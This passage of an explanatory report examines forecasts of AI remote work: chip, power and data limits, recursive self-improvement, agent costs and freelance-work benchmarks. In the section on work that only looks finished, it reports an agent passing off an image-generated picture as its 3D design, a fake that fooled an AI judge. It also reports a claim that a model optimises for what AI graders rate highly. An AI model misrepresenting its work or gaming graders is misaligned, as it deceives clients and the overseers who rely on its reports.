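Chips are probably the hardest of these limits to get around. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes all the leading AI chips. It has increased production quickly by switching capacity from mobile phone chips to AI chips, but it is running out of capacity to switch. New factories need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. If chip output grows 20% a year and each chip improves by 30%, computing power grows by a factor of 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56 a year. At that rate, it takes about two and a half years to get the increase that now takes one. AI chips also need fast memory, which only a few companies make, so a memory shortage could slow the build-out even if TSMC and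 ASML met their targets.

Electricity looks like an easier problem to solve. It is a small part of the cost of running AI, so data centres could pay two or three times the normal price. Todd cites forecasts of AI's share of US power in 2028 that range from 3.5% to 8.4%. Building power plants still takes years, and regulation or a lack of skilled workers could delay it.

In August 2026 Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. Todd puts the yearly revenue of the leading AI developers at about $100 billion and notes that it has more than tripled each year. He extrapolates this to $10 trillion around 2030, just under a tenth of today's world output, which would easily pay for larger training runs. But he also thinks that a system earning this much would be close to doing most remote work. The revenue forecast therefore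 assumes the progress that the revenue is supposed to fund. If agents stay unreliable, revenue will level off and developers won't have the money for the next increase in compute.

Training data divides the two sides more than the physical limits do. Aschenbrenner noted that Meta's Llama 3 had trained on more than 15 trillion tokens in 2024, while a cleaned-up copy of much of the internet held about 30 trillion. Repeating the same text helps at first, but the benefit almost disappears after 16 passes. He saw a real chance that this shortage would stall progress. Todd thinks reinforcement learning has largely solved the problem, because models now generate their own correct solutions. Transformer makes the same point about mathematics and code but suggests that AI will probably need new methods to learn from as few examples as people do. Kannegieter adds that much expertise was never written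 down. In bookkeeping, developers can generate as many practice ledgers as they want, but those ledgers include only the kinds of confusion that someone thought to add.

### AGI by about 2030, or slower progress

If growth in the inputs slows around 2030, an AI remote worker is much more likely to arrive before the slowdown than in any similar period after it. Aschenbrenner calls this "this decade or bust". Todd places the turning point between 2028 and 2032, when either progress slows or AI helps to overcome the limits.

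Aschenbrenner argues that because we don't know how much effective compute AGI needs, we should spread our uncertainty over orders of magnitude instead of years. Suppose an AI remote worker needs between zero and ten more orders of magnitude of effective compute than the best models at the end of 2026, with every value equally likely. At 1.1 orders of magnitude a year, developers cover 4.4 by the end of 2030, which gives them a 44% chance of success by then, or 11% a year. If compute and efficiency each grow by a factor of only 1.5 a year after that, developers cover 0.35 orders of magnitude a year, and the yearly chance falls to 3.5%.

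However, ten more years at 3.5% a year add another 35%, so success in the 2030s is almost as likely as success by 2030. The range of ten is invented, and a different one would change the percentages, but the yearly chance would still fall only to about a third of its earlier level. The argument therefore supports a peak in the yearly chance before the slowdown, but not the stronger claim that AGI is decades away if it doesn't arrive by 2030. Todd's own rough odds also leave room for a middle outcome. He gives 40% to transformative AI within the next few years, 30% to a slower path that gets there before 2036, and 30% to everything else, though he says these figures can easily move by 25 points depending on the day.

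The same test works on METR's trend. Todd estimates that if growth in both compute and the research workforce slowed sharply, progress that used to take two years might take five to seven, or 2.5 to 3.5 times as long. The table shows the 80% time horizon with that slowdown beginning in January 2029. As before, the projection starts from 3.1 hours in May 2026.

| Doubling time until 2029 | Horizon reaches a work-month | Horizon reaches a work-year |
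|---|---|---|
| 4 months | April 2028, before the slowdown | between February and August 2030 |
| 7 months | between September 2030 and June 2031 | between December 2035 and October 2038 |

At the recent pace of progress, the slowdown comes so late that it delays the forecast date for work-year tasks by only about a year. At the older pace, it pushes that date from 2031 to the second half of the 2030s. Measurements over the next two or three years will reveal a good deal about which outcome is more likely, well before developers reach most of the limits.

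Another assumption is that developers can give agents the abilities they still lack by spending more. If agents lack a way to learn on the job, developers may need an idea that nobody has had yet. More researchers and experiments make such an idea more likely, but don't guarantee when it will come. Todd estimates that a new driver of progress appears every year or two, but that a fundamental advance such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, appears only about once a decade.

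### Agents that improve their successors

Progress might not slow at all if agents take over the research. AI research is largely a remote job that involves reading papers, proposing experiments, writing code and interpreting results. Agents that did it well could help build agents that did it even better, a loop that people in the field call recursive self-improvement. Aschenbrenner thought that automated researchers could fit a decade of progress in algorithms, about five orders of magnitude, into a year. He accepted that a shortage of compute for experiments would hold them back, and assumed that a million times more research effort would make progress only ten times faster.

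Whether the loop keeps going depends on how much each round adds. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* defines the returns to research as a number *r*, where doubling research effort multiplies software efficiency by 2^*r*. If *r* is 1, efficiency also doubles, so the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, who can then double efficiency again. If *r* is above 1, each round's gain is larger than the last. If *r* is 0.5, the first doubling of effort multiplies efficiency by 1.41, the next round multiplies it by 1.19, and the gains keep shrinking, so the total gain only approaches a doubling.

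In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) divided the self-improvement loop into links and examined how strongly each link responds to the one before. Multiplying these responses, which economists call elasticities, gives the strength of the whole loop. They roughly calculated in September 2026 that such loops were not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by themselves, though they seemed to be getting stronger.

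Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, also concluded that month that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If a self-sustaining loop has a strength of 1, he estimates the present one at 0.1 to 0.2. A 10% improvement from human researchers would then grow to between 11% and 12.5% after all the rounds of feedback, which would be useful but far from an explosion. Naam says the data are poor and he could be wrong, as forecasters have often underestimated AI.

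Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that recent models of intelligence explosions neglected the time each round of AI improvement takes, and so made runaway growth look easier to reach than it is. If training and testing a new AI model takes six months, only two rounds can happen a year, however quickly agents write code.

If agents speed up only part of a job, the rest of the job limits the overall gain. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* applies this principle, known as Amdahl's law, to AI research. For example, if half of a researcher's time goes on code and agents make that half 100 times faster, the whole job goes just under twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this limit, in which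 agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

### How much agents already speed up AI research

Most measurements of the loop come from companies that benefit when people believe their models are powerful.

| Measure | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's code written by Claude | over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025 | Anthropic |
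| Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic, with its own models doing the rating |
| Automated "research intern" | reached in September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Anthropic staff's own productivity | about 12 times higher with the best internal model | Anthropic staff, in informal polls |
| Speed of improvement in Anthropic's models | about twice as fast as before October 2025 | METR, from Anthropic's data |

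The share of code is the weakest indicator of the speed of research. A company can produce far more code without making discoveries faster, and people still choose what to build. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, which reports the figure, notes that some parts of the work are much harder to automate, such as negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitized. The 26% figure is more relevant, but humans still supervise the work that Claude leads.

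OpenAI's intern is a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. However, by OpenAI's own figures above, its agents still fail most tasks that take a person four to eight hours. An employer might be happy with such an intern for some tasks, but could not leave it to do a week's work unsupervised.

METR's study is the best evidence so far because outsiders did the analysis. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR takes no payment for such work. METR estimates a speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and guesses that AI caused about 80% of it. METR gave little weight to polls in which staff claimed to be 12 times more productive, because people answered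 quickly and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company.

In September, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration. The change since then comes partly from newer data. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic first estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, then about 1.7 times, and that METR reached 1.9 by adding models Anthropic had not released. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that, shortly before METR published, Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI.

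Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That may be true, but readers still have to take the 80% guess on trust.

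According to Hyperdimensional, some sceptics think Anthropic's growing spending on compute better explains the gains. METR's finding does not fully answer them because it concerns training compute, and a company also uses chips to run experiments and its own agents. More chips for those uses would speed up research too. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarizes related work by economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress has sped up but each step costs more than the last.

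METR's estimate is compatible with the weak feedback loops that Cunningham and Naam describe, because a one-time speed-up can be large even if it does not cause further speed-ups. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, AI could produce that speed-up by cutting the time for 44% of the work to zero and leaving the rest unchanged. Further gains would then require agents to take over parts of the remaining 56%, which probably involves more judgement. METR saw no major obstacle to faster progress in the next 12 months, but it said that it had little confidence in this conclusion and that its view of the obstacles had changed several times during the study.

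The effect on remote work also depends on what the faster research improves. Cunningham and colleagues allow that AI could quickly improve in narrow ability, at the tasks AI researchers test, without improving in broad ability, at work that people pay for. METR's finding covers only well-specified tasks. Faster AI research would bring an automated bookkeeper sooner if it produced models that learn from few examples. If it mainly produced models that are better at programming, developers would still have to collect examples from real offices, where the ledgers show what a bookkeeper entered but rarely why.

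## How many agents data centres could run and at what cost

The supply of AI remote workers would depend on inference compute, the computing power used to run trained models. Each new human bookkeeper takes years to train, but a developer that trains one model able to keep a firm's books can run as many copies as it has chips for.

### Epoch AI's estimate

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many agents the chips of the next few years could run. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) count each continuously running session of a model like those behind Claude Code as one agent.

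Memory limits how many agent sessions can share a chip. For each session, the chip keeps a working record of everything processed so far, called the key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to process the whole history again at every step. According to the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis, agent sessions run to tens or hundreds of turns and build up long contexts quickly. Their caches therefore take up a lot of space.

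AI chips hold the cache in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is hard to make in quantity. Lee reports in *AI's memory boom faces a costly reality check* that, according to the manufacturer Micron, HBM needs about three times as many silicon wafers as ordinary memory for the same capacity. Epoch treats HBM as the bottleneck in chip production. It took projected HBM shipments from 2025 through 2027, calculated how many Nvidia GB300 chips that memory could supply, and multiplied by the number of agents one GB300 can run.

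| Step | Most capable models | DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model |
|---|---|---|
| GB300-equivalent chips | about 33 million (inferred) | about 33 million (inferred) |
| Agents per chip | about 1 to 5 (inferred) | 57.5 (inferred) |
| Agents running at once | 33 to 167 million | 1.9 billion |
| Full-time workers with the same weekly hours | 140 to 700 million | 8 billion |

The last step converts agents into workers. An agent can run all 168 hours of the week and a full-time employee works about 40, so each agent works as many hours as 168/40 = 4.2 employees. Dividing Epoch's 140 to 700 million workers by 4.2 gives the number of agents.

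The inferred figures assume that Epoch used a published test result. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA GB300 Shows 20x Agentic AI Performance Gain Over Hopper* gives 57.5 agents per GB300, so 1.9 billion agents would need 33 million chips, which is plausible. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, cite an Epoch count of about 20 million AI chips in August 2026, doubling roughly every nine months. At that rate there would be nearly 70 million by the end of 2027, though many would be weaker than a GB300.

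### What could change the estimate

The choice of model matters most. The same chips could run 11 to 57 times as many DeepSeek agents as top-tier agents, so the number of potential AI bookkeepers depends heavily on how good a model needs to be to do bookkeeping.

The next big assumption is that every chip runs agents. Developers also need chips for training and experiments, and Li and Bye assume in their revenue estimate that only 20% of the compute serves paying customers. If the top-tier agents ran on the same 20%, they could work as many hours as 28 to 140 million full-time workers. The United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers, so the digital workforce could be smaller or larger than the country's knowledge workforce.

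Real chips may also run fewer agents than calculated. Epoch's separate index estimates how many agent requests each type of chip could serve in theory. When Epoch checked the index against the model Kimi K3, a GB300 chip delivered about half the predicted output, according to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Data-centre construction could also delay the chips' deployment.

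Counting all the memory as if it went into GB300s makes the estimate too high in some cases and too low in others. Digital Citizen estimates that an H200, an older Nvidia chip, can run only 1.4 agents, so memory that went into H200s supports far fewer agents than Epoch's method implies. But some of the later memory will go into Nvidia's next chip, the VR200, which Epoch expects to have about 2.2 times the inference capacity of a GB300.

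Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that, by the same index, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Much of the difference came from the new generation of Nvidia chips, and Epoch expects growth to slow.

#### Hours and speed

Matching the number of hours people work is a poor guide to how much work agents get done. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI systems, measures how many DeepSeek agents a system can run at once while each produces 20, 60 or 180 tokens a second. Even the slowest of these rates, 20 tokens a second, is 12 times the 100 tokens a minute that Aschenbrenner assumed for human thought.

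However, agents also use far more tokens than people do. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 224,000 tokens per task on OSWorld 2.0, where the median task took a person 1.6 hours. At Aschenbrenner's rate for human thought, a person thinks fewer than 10,000 tokens in that time. At 20 tokens a second, the agent would need about three hours to produce its output, longer than the person took. It would need about one hour at 60 tokens a second and about 20 minutes at 180. To make agents faster, a provider has to run fewer of them on each chip.

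### What an hour of agent work costs

Li and Bye calculate that if AI companies earned money from 20% of the compute at current prices, they would take in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Dividing this revenue by the hours the agents would run gives a price per agent-hour. At the low end, 20% of 33 million agents running all year is about 58 billion hours, so $2.6 trillion works out to $45 an hour. At the high end, the same calculation gives $18. These prices assume that the low revenue estimate goes with the low agent count and the high estimate with the high count. The opposite pairing gives a range of $9 to $91.

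A price per finished task is more useful to an employer, and we can estimate one roughly from the OSWorld 2.0 figure of 224,000 output tokens. If a provider charges $25 per million output tokens, a round number for illustration, those tokens cost $5.60. The model also has to read its history at every step. If it takes 200 steps with an average of 100,000 tokens in its context, it reads 20 million tokens, about 90 times as many as it writes.

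At $5 per million, that reading would cost $100. But providers charge much less for cached text, and at a tenth of the price the reading costs $10. This discount matters because agents mostly reread old text. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, cached prompts account for over 85% of agent tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. One attempt at the task therefore costs about $16, excluding the smaller cost of reading each new screenshot for the first time.

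If a bookkeeper costs her firm $30 an hour, 1.6 hours of her time costs $48, three times as much as the agent's attempt. But the attempt may fail, so someone has to check the work.

### Paying for failures and checks

Suppose each attempt costs *a*, checking it costs *k*, and the chance that it passes is *p*. If attempts are independent, the firm needs 1/*p* of them on average, so the expected cost of one accepted result is

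cost = (*a* + *k*) / *p*

An attempt costs $16 and the bookkeeper's 20-minute check costs $10, so each try costs $26. At a 50% success rate, an accepted result costs $52 on average, slightly more than paying her to do the work herself.

Repeated attempts at a task often aren't independent, as GPT-5's results on METR's tasks showed, and a firm that kept retrying a task the agent always fails would never get an accepted result. A safer policy is to let the agent try once and give the task to the bookkeeper if it fails. If her work on a task costs *w*, this policy costs *a* + *k* + (1 − *p*)*w* per task on average.

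| Success rate | Retry until accepted | Try once, then use the bookkeeper | Retry, with attempts 13 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $130 | $64 | $56 |
| 50% | $52 | $50 | $22 |
| 90% | $29 | $31 | $12 |

Both policies cost less than the bookkeeper's $48 only when *p* is above (*a* + *k*)/*w*, which here is 26/48, or 54%. Opus 4.8 fully completed about a fifth of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks, so at these prices an employer would have lost money by using it for typical ones. An employer could do better by giving the agent only the kinds of task it usually gets right.

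The result depends heavily on the cost of checking. A bank reconciliation might take a minute to check, but if the bookkeeper has to read every document again to check the boiler entry, *k* approaches *w* and the agent saves nothing at any success rate. The formula also assumes that she catches every mistake. A mistake she misses costs the firm money later, perhaps much more than the agent saved.

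### Whether finished work is getting cheaper

Epoch found that the cost of reaching a fixed AI benchmark score falls 13-fold each year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) explains that Epoch looked for the cheapest way to reach given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

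The price of an ability falls fastest when it is new. Epoch found that the price falls 66% a quarter at first (75-fold a year), slowing after two years to 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year). If bookkeeping followed this pattern, the first agent able to do the job might cost as much as a person and then become very cheap within a year or two.

In a comment on the article, a reader called Mira objected that the price of completed work also includes retries, checking and the person who signs it off, so it should fall much more slowly. Another reader, Nils Lehr, noted that investors have covered AI companies' losses, so part of the fall in prices may be a subsidy. Lee also wants to measure cost per completed task, and cites research in which the same model's token use on the same problem varied 30-fold. A firm that knows the price per token may therefore still struggle to predict what a job will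 cost.

Mira's objection is right for work that a person has to check. In the table's last column, the price of an attempt falls 13-fold, from $16 to $1.23, but the cost of an accepted result falls only 2.3-fold because the check still costs $10. Even if attempts were free, the cost of an accepted result would fall only 2.6-fold. To make accepted results much cheaper than that, agents have to succeed more often or make their work easier to check.

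When attempts are cheaper, a firm can run several agents on the same task and compare their answers before a person looks at any of them. Lee reports an experiment at KAIST, a South Korean university, in which an agent that repeatedly revised its answers used 136.5 times the energy of an ordinary chatbot reply. Exploring several solutions at once took less than half that energy and raised accuracy from 67% to 82%.

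### Whether scarce compute would leave paid work for people

People could still have paid work even if agents become better than them at every remote job. The economist Noah Smith uses comparative advantage to argue this in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. A person has a comparative advantage in whatever they do best relative to the other things they could do, even if somebody else does all of it better. Smith's example is a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but still pays the secretary to type, because typing would take time away from deals.

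If agents were scarce, they would be in the venture capitalist's position. Suppose an agent does three hours' worth of bookkeeping in one hour, and drug companies will pay $200 for an hour of its time. A small firm would have to match that price, so automating an hour of its bookkeeper's work would cost about $67. If she earns $30 an hour, she would keep her job even though the agent is faster.

If agents become so plentiful that the price drops to $3 an hour, the same work costs $1. The bookkeeper still has a comparative advantage in something, but she would have to accept $1 an hour to compete at bookkeeping. In general, the most she can charge and still be cheaper than the agent is

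highest competitive wage = price of an agent-hour / hours of her work that the agent does in it

Comparative advantage therefore guarantees that there is something for people to do, but it doesn't guarantee a living wage. Smith accepts this and claims only that well-paid work for nearly everyone is possible. One condition that would secure it is a constraint that limits the amount of AI without also limiting people, such as a shortage of chips or restrictions on the energy and land that data centres use. He worries that without such a constraint, AI could take the energy and land that people need to live, and he favours laws to prevent that.

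#### Scarcity or glut

Some evidence suggests that compute will stay scarce. Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. AI research alone could use a lot of compute. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use*. Cheaper agents might also increase total demand, because firms would use them for work that nobody does today.

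Li and Bye think a glut is possible too. The revenue they calculate is 25 to 50 times the $105 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning together by August 2026 (Epoch AI, 2026). If customers don't want that much agent work at current prices, providers will have to cut prices or leave chips idle.

Scarce chips would protect some jobs much more than others. On the figures above, a GB300 running top-tier agents would earn about $45 to $91 an hour. If it ran 57.5 DeepSeek agents instead, each would have to earn only $0.80 to $1.60 an hour to bring in the same amount. So if such a model could do a bookkeeper's work at her speed, with no need for checking, she would have to charge under $2 an hour to compete, even while companies were competing for chips. Chip time would have to cost about 20 to 40 times as much before she could charge $30 an hour.

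Smith's argument is therefore strongest for work that only the most expensive models can do. As prices fall, cheap models can do more jobs reliably, and those jobs lose that protection. A limit on data centres would have to be very tight to restore it.

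## How agents perform when tested on real work

The cost of finished work depends heavily on how often an agent's attempts pass. Some of the best evidence on pass rates comes from tests in which agents attempt work that someone has already paid a person to do.

### The Remote Labor Index

Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) from freelance projects (Mazeika, Gatti et al., *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). They recruited 358 experienced freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After removing unsuitable projects, they had 240, including some they found online and used with the creators' permission.

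Every project has a written brief, a folder of files and the deliverable a professional produced. The agent gets the brief and the files and has to produce its own version. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives examples. One freelancer spent 60 hours on a 3D model of earbuds and five animations of their features. Another took 30 hours to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for specified instruments.

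The projects took the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200. The averages are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects took over 100 hours or cost over $10,000.

The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, including architecture, product design, video, audio and data analysis. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, work whose results take time to appear (such as improving a website's search ranking), and work that requires contact with a client, such as tutoring. They also left out back-end programming, because judges could not easily evaluate it in a web browser. Leaving out back-end programming probably lowers agents' scores, since they are relatively good at programming, while leaving out client contact probably raises them. A language model should handle a bookkeeper's ledgers better than 3D modeling, but a bookkeeper also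 spends part of the week getting answers from the business's owner, which no RLI project includes.

People judge every deliverable by comparing the agent's files with the professional's and deciding whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but found that a deliverable could meet the items and still fall below professional standards.

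Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the test's leaderboard, reports that three people evaluate each project and that evaluators agree 94.4% of the time. High agreement is easy to reach when nearly everything fails, since two judges who each passed a random 2.5% of the deliverables would agree 95% of the time. Agreement on borderline deliverables would be more informative. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, part of a series that reviews benchmarks, lists the test's status as "Not enough info".

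### From 2.5% to 15.8%

When RLI came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. About eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed about 16%.

Fable 5 has two reported success rates because its evaluation was interrupted. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports 16.1%, which corresponds to 35 successes on the 218 projects evaluated before the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 remaining projects, its rate would have been 14.6%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now reports 15.8%, which corresponds to 38 successes on 240 projects.

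The table shows how the best scores developed. The project counts are calculated from the percentages.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 | $30 budget per project |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 | More software and time than in the first round |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 | Claude Cowork, a commercial scaffold |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 | Codex with computer use, $50 budget |
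| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 | Claude Code with computer use, $50 budget |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | Claude Code with computer use, $150 budget |

Scale AI's leaderboard has no scores for anything newer than Fable 5, such as GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.2, so 15.8% is probably too low for the best agents of late 2026.

With so few successes, luck could explain most of the differences between neighbouring rows, but not the whole rise. A standard 95% interval is about 1% to 5% for 6 successes and about 12% to 21% for 38.

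Better test conditions account for part of the gain. According to Brand and Burnham, agents in the first round ran in the researchers' own scaffolds, with one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By the time the researchers tested Opus 4.5, they were giving agents more time and more of the relevant software, but it still completed under 4% of the projects.

For the three newest models, the Center for AI Safety switched to the scaffolds that programmers use every day. It gave each agent a Linux desktop with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a powerful graphics chip when needed. It also added a critic, a separate agent that reviewed the deliverable as a demanding client would. The worker agent revised its work until the critic had no more objections or the money ran out. The Center says the critic helps because worker agents are usually too optimistic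 about their own output.

The published scores don't include an older model under the new conditions, so we can't separate the effect of the models from the effect of the setup. The fairest comparison is between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which both ran in Claude Code. Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects, though it had three times the budget because its tokens cost more.

That budget is large for projects with a median price of $200. If Fable 5 succeeds as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones, a client who lets it try once and pays a person when it fails would save an average of $100 per project in freelancers' fees. To save money overall, the client would have to spend less than that on the attempt and its check together. Mazeika and colleagues measure savings with what they call autoflation, which is more generous because it leaves out the cost of failed attempts.

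Between Manus and Fable 5, the odds of an agent completing a project rose about sevenfold, from 1:39 to roughly 1:5. At that pace, agents would complete half of the projects after another seven months, in early 2027. But this extrapolation relies on two measurements, and a one-off improvement in scaffolds and budgets can't be repeated every eight months.

### Work that only looks finished

Scale AI found that 45.6% of the early failed deliverables were of amateur quality and 35.7% were incomplete, such as a video that stopped too soon. Files were corrupt, empty or in the wrong format in 17.6% of the failures, and parts were inconsistent in 14.8%, as when a house changed shape from one view to the next. Some deliverables had more than one fault. The few successes were mostly audio work, logos and advertisements, written reports and data retrieval.

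Newer agents make mistakes that are harder to spot. In one project, a client wanted a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but up close, the prongs that hold the stone were crude. The Center for AI Safety illustrates its results with three Fable 5 deliverables, none acceptable as finished work.

GPT-5.5 produced a more troubling deliverable. The client had supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a clean plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. The agent's picture looked good, but an image generator had made it, and it did not show the agent's 3D model, which was misshapen and had no surface textures. The client might not discover this until they tried to move the bath.

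A fake like this can also fool an automated judge. Human evaluation is expensive, so the Center built an AI judge that opens both deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the agent's. The Center adjusted the judge until its pass rate for four earlier agents matched the 3.3% found by human evaluators, then tried it on two newer models.

| Model | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
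| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

People had rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 deliverables that the AI judge passed. The Center says this is because a judge has to open the files in professional software and use it competently, which agents are still bad at. For example, the judge would have had to inspect the 3D model to catch the bathroom picture. The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help developers see which of two agents is better, but clients could not use it to estimate how often they would get usable work.

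The critic in the new scaffold is also an agent, so it probably has the same blind spot. Training may make this worse if developers reward models for scoring well with automated graders. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator thezvi thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression, but it is a reason to prefer human judgement when it disagrees with an AI grader's.

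### Long projects were no harder

METR's time horizons depend on agents failing more often at tasks that take people longer. The Center for AI Safety grouped the RLI projects by how many hours they took the freelancers, to check whether this holds there. The agents' success rate did not fall on longer projects, and if anything it rose slightly.

The kind of work mattered more than how long it takes a person. Agents still can't transcribe a piece of music, which can be quick for a skilled musician, or playtest a game that runs in real time. Yet they can finish some digital art and programming in minutes that would take a person hours. Brand and Burnham suggest that multimedia projects take people a long time because they involve many fiddly details. Those details need not make a job harder for software.

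The evidence is rough, because the freelancers reported their own hours and the three newest models had only 73 successes between them. But it is enough to rule out a drop in success rate on longer projects as steep as the one METR sees in software tasks. So we can't assume that agents will complete freelance projects of a given length by the date METR's trend predicts for software tasks of that length.

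### Why similar models scored 4%, 30% and 74%

RLI scores look very low compared with scores on two other tests of valuable work. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US output. APEX-Agents, from Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers, covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Brand and Burnham compared the three tests in February 2026.

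| | RLI | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 | 480 | 1,320 |
| Origin | Completed freelance jobs | Experts wrote them to be hard for AI models | Experts wrote them |
| Typical output | Designs, video, audio | A written answer | Documents and spreadsheets |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Files supplied | Only what the task needs | Many irrelevant files too | Only what the task needs |
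| Grader | People | An AI model with a rubric | People |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 30% | 74% |

On GDPval, experts preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's output to a professional's on 60% of tasks and called it a tie on 14%, for a combined score of 74%. The standard GPT-5.2 scored 71% at its highest effort setting, but it completed only 2.5% of RLI projects at medium effort. More effort might have improved the RLI result, though hardly enough to close the gap.

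Most of the gap probably comes from the type of output. A typical GDPval task is to prepare a quote for a medical-equipment customer from a price list, which a language model can do by reading text and writing a spreadsheet. An RLI project may need precise geometry or a soundtrack that matches the pictures, and language models are much weaker at this. The scaffolds of the time also had the agents work on Linux, where Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run, so they had to use less capable substitutes.

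Task length is a poor explanation for agents' scores. Success within RLI turned out not to depend on project length, although Brand and Burnham had thought the long projects were one reason for its low scores. Agents also did worse on two-hour APEX-Agents tasks than on seven-hour GDPval tasks.

APEX-Agents is hard partly because an agent must find the right material. In one task, it must decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law, using a folder that also contains another client's files and other countries' privacy laws. Its makers also revised tasks to make them harder for AI models, so the 30% may be lower than agents would score on a banker's or lawyer's ordinary work. The scaffold gave agents 79 tools, many of which only duplicated ordinary programming functions, and Brand and Burnham suspect this hurt the models' performance.

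GDPval, by contrast, overstates how well agents would do real work. The brief and its attachments give the agent almost everything it needs that isn't on the web. About 5% of the tasks are also easier in hindsight, such as a forecast-style analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025. Little is known about how the experts chose between two documents, and an expert might prefer the better-looking report without checking every figure as a paying customer would.

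A more basic limitation of all three tests is that someone writes a complete brief before the agent starts. In a real job, a business owner might ask a bookkeeper "can we afford the van?" and leave the bookkeeper to work out what that involves.

Later results for these two tests are hard to compare with the February ones. OpenAI now uses an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra while generating 22% fewer tokens, but we can't tell from a gain in points how often the model matched a professional. The 30% score on APEX-Agents is from Claude Opus 4.6 and is probably well below what current models could do. But all of that test's tasks are public, so a much higher score could partly reflect training on them. RLI's makers keep 230 of their 240 projects private to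 prevent this.

### Trying to automate a researcher's work

People can also test agents by handing over their own tasks. These tests lack the large sample and neat scoring of a benchmark, but the people running them know exactly what the work requires.

In early 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tested AI agents on three real work tasks. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, trying to get an agent to do it, and asked whether he would use the result (*How close is AI to taking my job?*, Epoch AI, 2026).

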